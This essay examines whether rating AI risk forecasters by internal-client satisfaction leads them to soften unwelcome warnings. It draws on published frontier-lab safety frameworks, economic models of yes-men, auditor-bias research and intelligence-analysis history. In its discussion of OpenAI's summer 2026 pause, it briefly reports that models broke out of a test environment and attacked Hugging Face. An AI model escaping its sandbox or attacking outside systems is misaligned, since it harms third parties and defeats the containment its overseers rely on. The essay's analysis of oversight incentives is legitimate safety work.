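# Rating AI risk forecasters by their internal clients' satisfaction, and what it does to unwelcome warnings

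## Risk forecasting teams in AI companies and the people who judge their work

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, employ *risk forecasters*, people or teams who estimate how likely a model or a decision is to cause harm, and how much. They test what a model can do, work out how someone might misuse it or how it might escape its operators' control, and advise on whether to train it further or release it. The *internal client* is whoever receives the forecast and acts on it, such as a product team preparing a launch, a research team planning a training run, or an executive who must approve either.

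Employers appraise forecasters as they appraise other staff, and the client is easy to ask. A *client satisfaction rating* is any appraisal of a forecaster based on how pleased the internal client is, whether the company learns this through a survey, a performance review or informal comments. Such ratings are reasonable for most internal services, because users can tell whether a service such as payroll works. Risk forecasting is different because the client often has a stake in the answer. An *unwelcome warning* is a forecast that, if believed, would make the client give up something it wants, such as a launch date. Whether satisfaction ratings lead forecasters to give fewer or softer warnings of this kind depends first on what forecasters produce, who receives it and who has a say over their careers.

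### What the forecasters produce

Three leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publish frameworks for this work. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the steps most fully. It covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. For each area, staff write a threat model, which describes how the harm could come about, and the company sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches the High threshold in biology, for example, if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. Models that reach High need safeguards before release, and those that reach Critical also need them during development.

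Every covered model then goes through automated tests. Staff decide in advance what score on each test would indicate that the model may have reached a threshold. To approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model, they test a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, with the best supporting software available. Even so, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. If doubt remains, the company can order slower studies, such as laboratory experiments or attacks by human experts. The test results go into a Capabilities Report. A second document, the Safeguards Report, lists the ways harm could occur, the protections against each, how well they work, and how much risk remains.

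OpenAI uses forecasts to decide whether to assess a model while it is still in development. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" slightly below the dangerous capability levels, so that staff get notice if a model might cross one of those levels before the next full assessment. Such predictions are hard to make. An October 2024 entry in Anthropic's log of changes to its safety policy (2026) concerns a safety margin that was meant to cover a sixfold scaling-up of its models. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed its evaluations to establish that margin and could not predict it with confidence using its existing techniques, so staff relied on observation and rough predictions.

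OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) is an example of a finished risk assessment. On September 1, 2026, the company announced that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, was the first to reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Astra had a perfect score on a public test of writing exploits for known software flaws. The evaluators worried that it might have seen the answers in training, so they built a private test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Experts also tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found ways to break both. OpenAI then judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm for release. As part of the evidence, it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, against 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The announcement gives no formula for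 converting a refusal rate into a chance of harm, so someone had to decide that the protections were enough.

Both conclusions about Astra are judgements of whether a standard was met, and neither includes a probability. OpenAI does say, however, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document for regulators in California and the European Union, that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence and loss of control over a model. Anthropic describes its Risk Reports as quantifying risk across all its deployed models. In these descriptions, neither company commits to giving a percentage for each launch.

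Whether the conclusion is a verdict or a probability, it contains a good deal of opinion. OpenAI calls its threshold decisions a holistic judgement on all the available evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic conceded that ruling out one of its thresholds, for models that automate AI research, required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Google DeepMind likewise expects some subjective analysis in its assessments, because the science is still developing. In theory, a wish to please the client could influence these subjective judgements most, since two honest experts can read the same test scores differently.

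### Who writes, who advises and who decides

At OpenAI, the Capabilities Report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of company leaders from several departments. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper study. Once it has the Safeguards Report, it can recommend release, request more testing, or propose stricter conditions. OpenAI asks it to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. That person decides which remaining risks to accept and can act without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The same person appoints the group's members and its chair. Members serve one-year terms and can be reappointed. A committee of the board can review a decision, and the board can reverse it.

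The staff who supply the group with evidence have recently moved. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team and spread the work across existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it, and a spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. TNW also reported that the company had folded safety back into its research organisation in July. If so, the people who assess models and the people who train them share superiors. OpenAI also said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework.

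Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, 2026, the company's own subject-matter experts assess the risks and write a Risk Report every three to six months, with separate analyses in between if a markedly more capable model appears. Colleagues comment on the draft, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders to do the same. The report and the comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide both whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do about training and release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, the board and the trust must also approve the report. At least 200 employees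 see the unredacted final text, so a forecaster at Anthropic has many readers besides the client.

Google DeepMind is less specific. Once a model reaches one of its capability levels, the company can release it to outside users or put it to high-risk internal use only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. At the more dangerous levels, that body also needs a safety case, a structured argument that the company has reduced the risk far enough. Google DeepMind does not name the body in the framework, and in the single paragraph on governance it states that responsibilities are clearly allocated but not to whom. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section thin. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases, and a council of senior managers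 and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, advises on longer-term risks and opportunities. Google does not state there whether the forum is the "governance function".

In all three companies, risk assessments formally go to executives or a committee. Much of the disruption from a bad result falls on product and research teams, and it can be severe. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was alarmed because its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software, and because early evidence suggested that Astra might be Critical. It paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run of that kind, which it restarted on August 28. New monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Even a research team that isn't cynical might hope that the next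 assessment finds no problems.

### Four ways of judging a forecaster

A company can judge its forecasters by four measures, of which client satisfaction is the quickest to collect. The client can report within days whether the forecast arrived on time, made sense and helped with the decision, and is often the only person who knows.

Assessing accuracy means comparing forecasts with events. Part of accuracy is *calibration*, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About one in ten of the outcomes to which a forecaster gives a 10% chance should occur. A single launch provides almost no evidence of calibration, and severe harms are rare, so a record takes a long time to build.

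A reviewer can also judge the method without waiting for any outcome. They can check whether the testers drew out the model's full ability, whether the testers considered that the model might have seen the test before, and whether the stated uncertainty is honest. Anthropic asks for something similar when it has colleagues search a draft Risk Report for methodological weaknesses and gaps in the analysis, although that review concerns the document and need not affect anyone's performance appraisal.

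The remaining measure is a forecaster's influence on decisions, such as whether their work led to a delay, a new safeguard or a cancelled run. This measure can reward a mistaken forecast that changed a decision, and it gives no credit for a correct finding that a model is safe if that finding did not affect a decision.

The same warning can score well on accuracy and method but badly on client satisfaction and influence. For example, a risk forecasting team may write a careful, accurate warning that irritates the client and has no effect on the launch. Much of the argument over client ratings is about how often this happens and whether a company could tell when it does.

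### How satisfaction enters an appraisal

The most visible way to rate forecasters by client satisfaction is a survey. The company sends the launch team a short form after each assessment, and managers average the scores. In performance reviews, the forecaster's manager asks clients for written comments and has to guess whether "hard to work with" refers to missed deadlines or to the conclusion. Promotion decisions leave less of a trace when one executive is responsible for both the launch and the forecaster's career, since that executive may act on the clients' satisfaction without ever writing about it. Where clients can choose whom to consult, they give the next assignment to forecasters they like, and the others gradually lose access and perhaps staff. All four practices are common in offices generally, but none is documented in the three companies' risk teams.

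OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not describe a formal satisfaction score for risk forecasters, or any other method of appraising them, in the procedure and governance passages of their safety frameworks. This is only weak evidence that they have none, since companies have little reason to put personnel rules in a safety framework. The question therefore concerns informal versions of the rating and a formal practice that a company could adopt.

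The public record shows that people who receive the forecasts have power over the careers of those who make them. At OpenAI, the executive who receives the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations also chooses its members each year. The company says it aims for a mix of continuity and fresh perspectives, and a spokesperson gave the same reason to the newsletter Obsolete in April 2025. Neither statement mentioned the executive's satisfaction with the group's work. In 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's leadership had moved Aleksander Mądry, who set up the Preparedness team, to research on reasoning. The company called this a bigger role in research, while a person who saw the announcement thought the new role was less prominent. Nothing in the report suggests that the move was connected to a forecast.

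Anthropic addresses the incentive in writing only for external reviewers. It wants them to have reason to be candid, "rather than focused on writing comments that Anthropic will approve of". The policy's drafting procedure sets no similar condition for the internal experts.

### A running example

In a hypothetical case, a company plans to release a model on a fixed date. A risk forecaster has studied the test results and the safeguards, and honestly estimates a 12% chance of serious misuse after the launch. The launch team has never stated a figure, but its plans and remarks in meetings lead the forecaster to believe that the team thinks the chance is about 3%.

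The launch team is the internal client, and its opinion of the forecaster's work will count in the next appraisal. If the team accepted the 12% figure, it would have to postpone the release or add safeguards, so the forecast is an unwelcome warning. The forecaster can report 12%, report a lower number, or write that there is "some risk of misuse", which the team may read as agreement. The last two would be *shading*, which means reporting a lower risk or a vaguer forecast than one believes.

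Nothing in the case makes the forecaster right. The launch team may know things about the model's users that make 3% the better estimate.

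## The case that client ratings suppress warnings

If a launch team dislikes warnings and also rates its forecasters, a forecaster with a 12% estimate has an obvious reason to soften it. Economists and psychologists have described several less obvious reasons, some of which would apply even if the team were fair-minded and the forecaster had no wish to mislead anyone. Most of this work is theoretical. The data supporting parts of it come from auditors, police officers, utility regulators and experiment participants, and none come from AI companies.

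### Guessing what the client thinks

An employer who hires an expert usually cannot see how hard the expert works, and may never learn whether the advice was right. Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) examines what happens when the employer judges the advice by its own opinion instead. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains the model in plain language. A boss has a rough estimate of some quantity, and an employee can work to get a better one. If nobody will ever know more than these two estimates, the boss can reward effort only by paying the employee for coming close to the boss's own estimate.

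The rule works well as long as the employee cannot tell what the boss thinks. Careful work brings the employee's estimate nearer to the truth and so, on average, nearer to the boss's. But an employee who picks up hints of the boss's opinion can match it with less work. In Prendergast's model, the pull toward *conformity*, moving a report toward what the rater seems to believe, is a by-product of trying to make people work hard, and it can arise even when the boss is not vain and the employee is not cowardly.

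The running example shows roughly how large the effect is. The forecaster's tests put the risk at 12%, and the forecaster has a hint that the launch team's private estimate is 3%. Suppose the forecaster started with a flat prior, meaning every level of risk seemed equally likely before the tests. Suppose also that the errors in the forecaster's estimate, the team's estimate, and the forecaster's reading of the team are independent and equally large.

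What should the forecaster believe? The test result is one error away from the truth. The hint is two errors away, because the team may be wrong about the risk and the forecaster may be wrong about the team. The hint therefore deserves half the weight:

(2 × 12% + 1 × 3%) / 3 = 9%

A forecaster whose rating depends on agreement needs a different number, the best guess at the team's private estimate. Now the hint is one error away and the test result is two, so the weights change places:

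(1 × 12% + 2 × 3%) / 3 = 6%

Going from 12% to 9% is honest, since the launch team may know something about the model's users, but going further to 6% is conformity. The distortion grows as the forecaster gets better at guessing the client's estimate. If the forecaster knew for certain that the team's estimate was 3%, the honest pooled figure would be 7.5%, but the report that pleased the team most would be 3%. With no hint of the team's estimate, the forecaster would report 12% and the reward would work as the employer intended.

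However, conformity doesn't inherently favor good news, because a forecaster who conforms to a frightened client's beliefs will exaggerate the risk. If the tests point to 3% and the team seems to believe 12%, the honest pooled estimate is 6%, but the conforming forecaster reports 9%.

A client who understands all this could try to undo it by tripling the report and subtracting twice its own estimate. In the example, that gives 3 × 6% − 2 × 3% = 12%, the forecaster's original figure. But the calculation is exact only if the forecaster judged the team's estimate perfectly. It doubles any misjudgment, and across many forecasts the recovered figure has five times the variance (the usual measure of random error) of the forecaster's original estimate, so most of what the forecaster learned from the tests is lost.

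Making the reward smaller doesn't help much either. In this simple version, a forecaster with no other motive reports 6% whether the bonus for agreement is large or tiny. A smaller bonus helps only if the forecaster has some other reason to be honest, such as professional pride. Prendergast concludes that a firm may do best to drop incentive pay, accepting less effort in return for honest reports. Prendergast finds losses from conformity even among workers who don't mind uncertain pay, whereas economists usually explain weak incentives by workers' dislike of that uncertainty. The model also implies that firms will centralize decisions more than they otherwise would. In an AI company, executives could end up trusting their own sense of the risk because they have learned to discount the forecasters.

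Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, showed that employers need not choose between effort and honesty, because the right contract, which they call an integrity contract, can secure both. In a rough version for the running example, the company could ask the forecaster for two numbers, the estimate from the tests and a guess at the team's view. It would then weight them itself and pay according to how close the result comes to the team's private estimate. Honest answers of 12% and 3% produce the 6% that pays best, so the forecaster gains nothing by changing the 12%. Some dishonest pairs, such as 6% and 6%, would pay equally well, so a working contract would need further features. It would also need a client who writes down an estimate in advance and keeps it secret. A satisfaction survey has none of these features, so the result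 weakens the general claim that incentives corrupt reports more than it weakens the claim about client ratings.

A post on Overcoming Bias raises a different objection to the model. A boss who wanted honest effort would hide any opinion until the last moment, yet the bosses of yes-men typically make their opinions clear. One explanation in the post is that their own bosses judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. The leader of a launch team might be in that position. If executives take agreement between the team and the risk forecasters as a sign of competent planning, the leader has a reason to tell the forecasters early what the team thinks.

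### Warnings cost now and disasters come late

The timing of evidence biases client ratings toward reassurance even when the client has no particular estimate in mind. A warning burdens the client immediately. If the company heeds it and delays the release, the harm does not happen, and the client cannot tell a good warning from a false alarm. Reassurance looks right unless a disaster happens, which may be long after the appraisal.

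Suppose a client rates a forecaster 3 out of 5 for giving a warning. Reassuring the client gets the forecaster a 5, or a 1 if a disaster strikes before the performance review. If p is the chance of a disaster before the review, the average rating for reassurance is 5 − 4p, so a warning gets a better rating on average only if p is above 50%.

If the company would lose 1 unit from a delay and 100 from a disaster, and a delay would prevent the disaster, it should want a warning whenever the risk exceeds 1%. At the 12% risk in the running example, the company expects to lose 12 units by launching and 1 by waiting, but the forecaster expects about 4.5 points for reassurance and 3 for the truth. This comparison understates the forecaster's incentive to reassure, because it assumes that any disaster would happen before the review. If only 40% of disasters did, a forecaster who was certain that a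 disaster was coming would still expect 3.4 points for saying that all was well.

Harsher punishment for failed reassurance does not solve the problem on any ordinary scale, because the client would have to take off 200 points after a disaster to make the forecaster warn at 1%. Clients would help more by marking warnings down less. If a client gives a warning w points, the forecaster should warn when the risk is above (5 − w)/4. A client who gives 4.5 points for a well-made warning lowers the threshold to 12.5%, which is still just too high for the forecaster with a 12% estimate. A threshold of 1% requires a rating of 4.96, so in practice the client must not mind being warned at all.

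Clients may not take off as much as two points for a warning. Golman and Bhatia (2012), in *Performance Evaluation Inflation and Compression*, model a manager who wants to rate people accurately but feels worse about rating someone too low than too high. In their numerical example, average competence is 50 and the manager considers underrating six times as bad as overrating. Two employees whose performance looks like a 60 and a 40 receive ratings of about 61.5 and 48.7. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 13 because the manager allows for luck, and both ratings are higher than the manager's best estimates. If launch teams rated forecasters this way, a warning might lower a rating by a fraction of a point. But Golman and Bhatia also cite research in which 60 to 70% of employees were in the top two categories of a five-category scale. When nearly everyone has a 4 or a 5, a fraction of a point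 can decide who comes last. A team that has just lost its launch date may also have less sympathy for a forecaster than a manager has for an employee.

Prendergast's *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (2003) contains a fuller model of one-sided feedback. An official decides whether to grant someone a benefit. The applicant wants it whether or not they deserve it and complains only when wrongly refused, so wrongful approvals draw no complaints. Superiors investigate complaints, check some of the approvals, and penalize officials they find to be wrong.

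Consider an official who thinks that refusal is correct, and whose judgement is right with probability q. An honest refusal is wrong with probability 1 − q, and superiors then investigate the complaint with probability r(complaint). An approval is wrong with probability q, but superiors discover this only if they check an approval that nobody complained about, which they do with probability r(no complaint). The official will refuse honestly only if

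(1 − q) × r(complaint) ≤ q × r(no complaint).

Suppose an official is right 90% of the time and superiors investigate every complaint. To keep the official honest, they must also check at least one in nine of the approvals that draw no complaint. If they check only 10%, the share of approvals that an honest official would get wrong, an honest refusal carries a 10% risk of a penalty and a dishonest approval a 9% risk, so the official approves. Prendergast shows that the official always gives in this way if the cost of checking rises with the square of how often superiors check and they check only as much as each case justifies. The problem is much worse when the official is less sure. One who is right 60% of the time will refuse honestly only if superiors check at least two in three of the approvals that draw no complaint.

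A risk forecaster is in a similar position if the client protests about false alarms but keeps quiet about false reassurance. The company can respond as the superiors in Prendergast's model do, by ignoring some legitimate complaints and examining more of the cases in which everyone seems happy. It then leaves some real errors uncorrected and re-examines some forecasts that were fine. When clients report every error, whichever way it goes, the model has no such conflict and honest reporting needs no special protection. Prendergast (2002) makes the general point in *Consumers and Agency Problems* that feedback from consumers improves decisions when they want what the employer wants, and can do harm when they don't.

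The best theoretical argument against client ratings may come from Prendergast's account of why organizations use officials. In that account, they do so only where they cannot trust consumers to choose for themselves, which is also where consumers' complaints are least trustworthy. By the same reasoning, a company that trusted its launch team to weigh the risks fairly could let the team decide. If it employs independent forecasters because it lacks that trust, it also has reason to distrust the team's ratings of them. The parallel is incomplete, because Prendergast's consumers know the truth and want the wrong thing. A launch team may have good aims but lack the skill to test for risks, in which case the company needs a forecaster for expertise and has less reason to distrust the team's opinion.

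Prendergast supports the model with evidence from the Los Angeles Police Department, which had long been reluctant to pursue complaints against its officers. In 1998 it began to investigate all complaints more seriously. It suspended or fired over 10% of its officers in the next few years, against less than 0.05% a year before. By 2001 narcotics arrests had fallen by roughly half, and officers had become noticeably less willing to confront suspects. Fear of complaints seems to change what people do. However, it is unclear from these figures how many of the missing arrests would have been justified, and a lukewarm survey response is a much milder threat than dismissal.

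Prendergast says the model fits best where the people who lose from a wrongful approval don't know about it or cannot organize. It therefore fits some AI harms better than others. A gradual rise in fraud that nobody can trace to one AI model would bring few complaints, while a spectacular cyberattack would bring them from victims, journalists and governments, and would probably hurt the launch team too.

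### Agreement as a sign of competence

A client that cares only about accuracy can still penalize warnings. Suppose a launch team has no stake in the launch date and only wants to know which of its forecasters are good. It believes there is a 90% chance that the new model is safe. Half of the forecasters are good and reach the right verdict 90% of the time, while the other half guess. The team assumes that they all report their verdicts honestly.

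A forecaster then calls the model unsafe. Given what the team believes, a good forecaster would reach that verdict only 18% of the time, and a guesser would reach it half the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that this forecaster is good falls from 50% to about 26%. If the verdict had been "safe", it would have risen to 62%. The team's reasoning is correct, but it gives a forecaster who anticipates it and wants a good reputation a reason to say "safe" whatever the tests indicate. A newspaper that wants a reputation for accuracy has a similar reason to slant its coverage toward what its readers already believe. Once forecasters start slanting their verdicts, those verdicts carry less information, and the team loses the accuracy it was trying to reward.

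The natural remedy is independent evidence of what happened. If the team later learns that the model was unsafe, it should assign a 64% chance that a forecaster who warned is good, and a 17% chance that one who reassured is good. But if the company heeds the warning and adds safeguards, the team may never find out what would have happened without them, and the forecaster who warned keeps the lower reputation.

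As with conformity, the direction of the effect depends on the client. A team that expected danger would think less of a forecaster who found none. Some people also gain by disagreeing. In *Yes-Men and No-Men*, Kim and Ryu describe a case in which only advisers know how good their own information is. An adviser can then look competent by defying an instruction, since someone with poor information would have deferred. One reader of the Overcoming Bias post had seen something similar among engineers who wanted to look smarter than their managers. Research staff at an AI company could well have the same habit, which would produce more warnings.

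### Who stays in the job

Client ratings can leave a company with too few warnings even if every forecaster reports exactly what they believe, because the ratings affect who does the forecasting. Honest experts differ in how serious they think an ambiguous test result is. If clients prefer the forecasters who are less worried, those forecasters get the next assignment and the better review, and nobody asks for the others.

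Small differences in how clients treat forecasters add up. Suppose a team has twenty forecasters, ten of whom tend to read ambiguous results as signs of serious risk. Each year, clients stop consulting 20% of the remaining forecasters in that group and 10% of those in the other. After five years, about three of the first group and six of the second remain. The more worried forecasters have gone from half of the team to little more than a third, though nobody has softened a forecast. If the remaining forecasters then choose the new recruits, the change may outlast the clients who caused it.

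Auditors face a similar problem because the companies they audit choose them. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) cites research showing that a company is more likely to switch auditors after a critical report. Even if a large audit firm could withstand losing any one client, its individual partners' careers depend heavily on particular accounts. A forecaster who always works with one product team could be just as dependent on that team, even if the risk department is secure.

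Promotion strengthens the incentive to please, since forecasters competing for one job must each impress the person who fills it more than their rivals do. Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, conclude that firms will respond to favoritism by tying pay less closely to performance and using bureaucratic rules to hand out rewards, even though those rules will sometimes reward the wrong person. They warn that the alternative, having someone higher up monitor supervisors' decisions, can also create yes-men.

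Selection could also favor warnings. People who think AI is dangerous may be more likely to apply for jobs in risk forecasting, and a team that starts with unusually many of them could lose some and still be more worried than the rest of the company. No AI company has published enough data on who joins and leaves these teams to show whether this happens.

### Vague wording, unasked questions and delay

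Few forecasters would need to report a false number to avoid giving an unwelcome warning. The forecaster in the running example can write that there is "some risk of misuse", which is true at both 3% and 12% and gives the launch team nothing to object to. A manager who compared forecasts with outcomes would find no error, because the forecast contains no probability to check.

A forecaster can also avoid finding bad news by skipping a test. Suppose a further test would show for certain whether the model will cause a disaster, and the forecaster would report the result honestly. Under the ratings described above, running the test has an expected score of 5 − 2q points, where q is the chance of disaster. Skipping it and reassuring the client has an expected score of 5 − 4qs, where s is the share of disasters discovered before the review. If s is below one half, skipping the test has the higher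 expected score. At a 12% risk, with one disaster in five discovered before the review, the forecaster expects 4.9 points without the test and 4.8 with it. The difference is small, but the test also takes time and may annoy the client, and the forecaster can skip it without saying anything false. OpenAI's slower studies, for example, depend on somebody saying that doubt remains.

Who writes the first draft also matters. Moore and colleagues report experiments in which people were more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves. An auditor only has to decide whether the client's accounts meet the rules, and can accept a doubtful figure without having written it. A forecaster would be in the same position if a launch team drafted its own risk statement and sent it to the forecaster for comment.

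Delay is harder to interpret. In Prendergast's model, superiors deliberately give officials extra time, because an official who is surer that a refusal is right has less to fear from a complaint. A forecaster might reasonably want more evidence before upsetting a client for the same reason. But when the release date is fixed, the evidence may become firm too late for the warning to be useful.

People can act this way just to avoid criticism, without being greedy or dishonest. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* models officials who want to serve the public but also dislike criticism, so they make decisions that keep interest groups quiet and their own mistakes out of view. The paper also reports that US state utility commissions whose members had longer terms reviewed prices more often, and that households in those states paid lower electricity bills. This is consistent with secure officials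 being more willing to provoke complaints, although other differences between the states could also explain the pattern. If the utility commissions are any guide, one-year terms give members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group little security.

### Bias without intent

Moore and colleagues argue that deliberate corruption is the exception among auditors, and that most professionals don't notice pressure gradually building on their conclusions, a process they call moral seduction. They therefore think the economic models, which treat a softened report as a choice, are usually wrong about auditors.

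Someone with a stake in a conclusion notices what supports it and looks for flaws in what doesn't. Even a superficial connection to one side of a dispute can lead people, including professionals, to interpret ambiguous information in that side's favor. A risk forecaster has a closer connection than that to the launch team, since they work for the same company and may report to the same senior managers. The forecaster might accept a good test result as it stands and ask for a bad one to be repeated. Each request would be defensible, but together they would lower the risk estimate, and the forecaster would sincerely believe the lower figure.

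Moore and colleagues also describe how small concessions might grow. In the first year, an auditor lets a client keep an accounting practice that the rules barely allow. In the second, the client goes slightly beyond the rules, and the auditor doesn't object because doing so would cast doubt on the earlier decision. In the third, the auditor endorses a clear violation, hoping the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth, both are hiding what they did. This is a hypothesis about cases such as Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, not a documented history. It could also apply to AI companies, because they assess one model after another against the same thresholds. A forecaster who accepted a generous reading for the last model has to explain why the same reading is unacceptable for the next.

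People's attitude to losses makes this worse. An auditor who objects is certain to lose income and goodwill immediately, while one who gives way only risks a larger penalty later. Moore and colleagues point to research in which people tended to risk a bigger loss rather than accept a sure one. A forecaster with that tendency would think a warning worthwhile only if the chance of disaster were even higher than the 50% in the earlier example.

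*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) is the best direct test of whether such bias is sincere. In its experiments, affiliation with an interested party swayed both what participants said publicly and what they judged privately, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. The researchers infer that participants believed their own biased assessments. If the same is true of risk forecasters, telling them to be honest will achieve little, and paying them for accuracy may achieve less than the economic models suggest.

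When American regulators held hearings on auditor independence in 2000, they searched for a memo or email that would prove intentional corruption, and the industry replied that nobody had shown a single audit to be tainted. Moore and colleagues answer that sincere bias leaves no such memo. They are right that the absence of one proves little, but their argument also makes the theory harder to refute, so support for it has to come from comparing people under different incentives. They concede that the evidence on how clients' power to hire and fire affects auditors is only indirect.

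Research has also found that people who must justify themselves to a powerful audience whose opinion they know tend to shift toward that opinion and then collect reasons for it. They think more self-critically when they respect the audience and cannot easily guess its views. A launch team that will rate the forecast has power over the forecaster, and its announced launch date makes its opinion clear.

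### When the pull is toward reassurance

Conformity can suppress warnings only if clients are more optimistic than their forecasters and the forecasters can tell. The same is true when clients judge competence by agreement. One-sided feedback can suppress warnings even without an optimistic client, as long as warnings lower the forecaster's rating more on average than reassurances do. That can happen simply because disasters are rare, and it is more likely if they come after the review. The forecaster must also care about the rating enough to outweigh professional pride, colleagues' respect and fear of the harm itself, except in the case of selection, which can change a team whose members don't care about ratings at all.

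The easiest of these assumptions to dispute is that internal clients at AI companies always prefer good news. OpenAI was alarmed enough in the summer of 2026 to pause some of its training. An executive who is that worried may reward alarming forecasts, and a forecaster who conforms would then overstate the risk. Clients' preferences could change from one month to the next in the same company, toward reassurance when a launch is close and toward alarm after an accident.

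With the costs assumed earlier, a rating deduction of more than 0.04 points is enough to make a forecaster keep quiet about a risk that the company would want to know about. Clients may not mark a careful warning down by much, since launch teams suffer when a release goes badly and some will be grateful to the person who stopped it. But even a small deduction could exceed that threshold. How much weight forecasters give to such deductions is unknown.

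Evidence about whether risk warnings are accurate arrives slowly. Severe harms are rare and may surface long after a release, and a company that acts on a warning often loses its only chance to learn whether the warning was right. Forecasters can also usually tell what a launch team hopes to hear, because the release date makes the team's preference clear.

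## The case for letting clients rate forecasters

People who want clients to rate forecasters argue that a forecast can't prevent harm if nobody uses it. A risk forecaster can be right about a danger and still fail because the report arrives after the launch meeting, addresses a question the launch team didn't have, or leaves the team with no idea what to do. The team will notice these failures before anyone else. Without the team's feedback, forecasters may keep writing accurate reports that don't affect any decisions.

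The fullest versions of this argument come from US intelligence, where analysts report on foreign dangers to officials who often have a policy at stake. Analysts have debated since 1949 how closely to work with these officials, whom they call consumers, customers or clients. Most who favor closeness want more contact and feedback, but only some want clients to give grades, so their case only partly supports client satisfaction ratings.

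### Kent and Kendall

Sherman Kent was a Yale historian who led a research division in America's wartime intelligence service. After the war, the State Department took over the research staff and split them among its policy bureaus, where they worked under the officials who made policy. Kent resigned in 1946 and wrote *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy* (1949). He thought good administration could solve some problems of working for these officials, such as their habit of asking trivial questions. But he saw only one way to stop analysts from bending their conclusions to fit a boss's wishes and fears, which was to keep the analysts in a separate organization.

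Kent also wanted analysts to pursue their clients energetically. Davis's *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949* notes that Kent called ignored intelligence "useless" and conceded that too much distance from policy was a greater danger than too little. He thought analysts needed the kind of guidance "any professional man must have from his client".

Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist who had briefly run Latin American research at the agency that became the CIA, reviewed the book the same year. He accused Kent of treating the future as "a tape all printed up inside a machine", which analysts read out to planners. Kendall thought analysts should help elected leaders influence events. For example, he wanted them to explain which factors would decide whether General de Gaulle took power, and how outsiders could affect those factors, rather than predict that the general would take power in six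 months. Kendall also objected that analysts never considered alternatives to current American policy, because they regarded such alternatives as a domestic matter.

In the running example, a forecaster who followed Kendall might report a 12% chance of serious misuse if the launch went ahead as planned, and 4% if the company first checked the identity of certain users. The launch team could act on that without the forecaster having softened the warning. A client who rewarded such work would improve it. However, Kendall wanted analysts to help leaders reach their goals, and a team whose main goal is a launch date may find a forecast of 3% even more helpful.

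Davis, who served under Kent at the CIA, doubts that Kent and Kendall ever had much of a debate. Kent thanked Kendall in the book's preface and apparently ignored the criticism afterward. Later, Kent put more weight on independence and less on guidance, warning that analysts who went "downtown" to the policy departments would "begin to serve power rather than truth".

### Relevance above detachment

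Davis believes that most CIA analysts of the 1960s and 1970s shared Kent's fear of close ties. Many assumed that people would read their work if it was good. Robert Gates, a CIA analyst who served on the White House's National Security Council staff under three presidents, saw that this often didn't happen. In *An Opportunity Unfulfilled* (1980), he wrote that the White House had in recent years ignored all but two or three National Intelligence Estimates, the agencies' most formal joint forecasts, because they usually came too late and were too equivocal. The analysts had little chance to learn this, because the White House treated silence as praise. Gates thought the lack of feedback before 1977 had damaged their work.

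Some of the presidents' complaints had little to do with quality. Gates noted that they disliked new assessments that undercut existing policies, such as a higher count of North Korean forces when the president wanted to withdraw American troops from South Korea. A satisfaction score would mix these complaints with justified ones about lateness.

Gates ran the CIA's analysis from 1982 to 1986 and pressed analysts to spell out what each assessment meant for American policy. Some resisted, citing Kent. In *The CIA and American Foreign Policy* (1987), Gates argued that the agency's effectiveness depends on whether officials heed its assessments. He knew that officials might judge an assessment by whether they agreed with it, since in 21 years he had never heard one call an assessment "cooked" if he agreed with it. But he trusted the agency's internal reviews and, above all, the bipartisan congressional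 committees that read the same reports to protect against this. The wide readership of Anthropic's Risk Reports inside the company may offer some of the same protection, but a forecaster who writes for a single launch team has much less.

In 1996 two expert panels sided with Gates. Davis recounts in *Improving CIA Analytic Performance* that a Council on Foreign Relations task force thought irrelevance was arguably a bigger problem than *politicization*, which means bending analysis, or its use, to suit a policy or its makers. Davis had told the other panel, a commission chartered by Congress, that an analyst in no danger of becoming politicized "is probably not doing his job", and the commission agreed with the task force.

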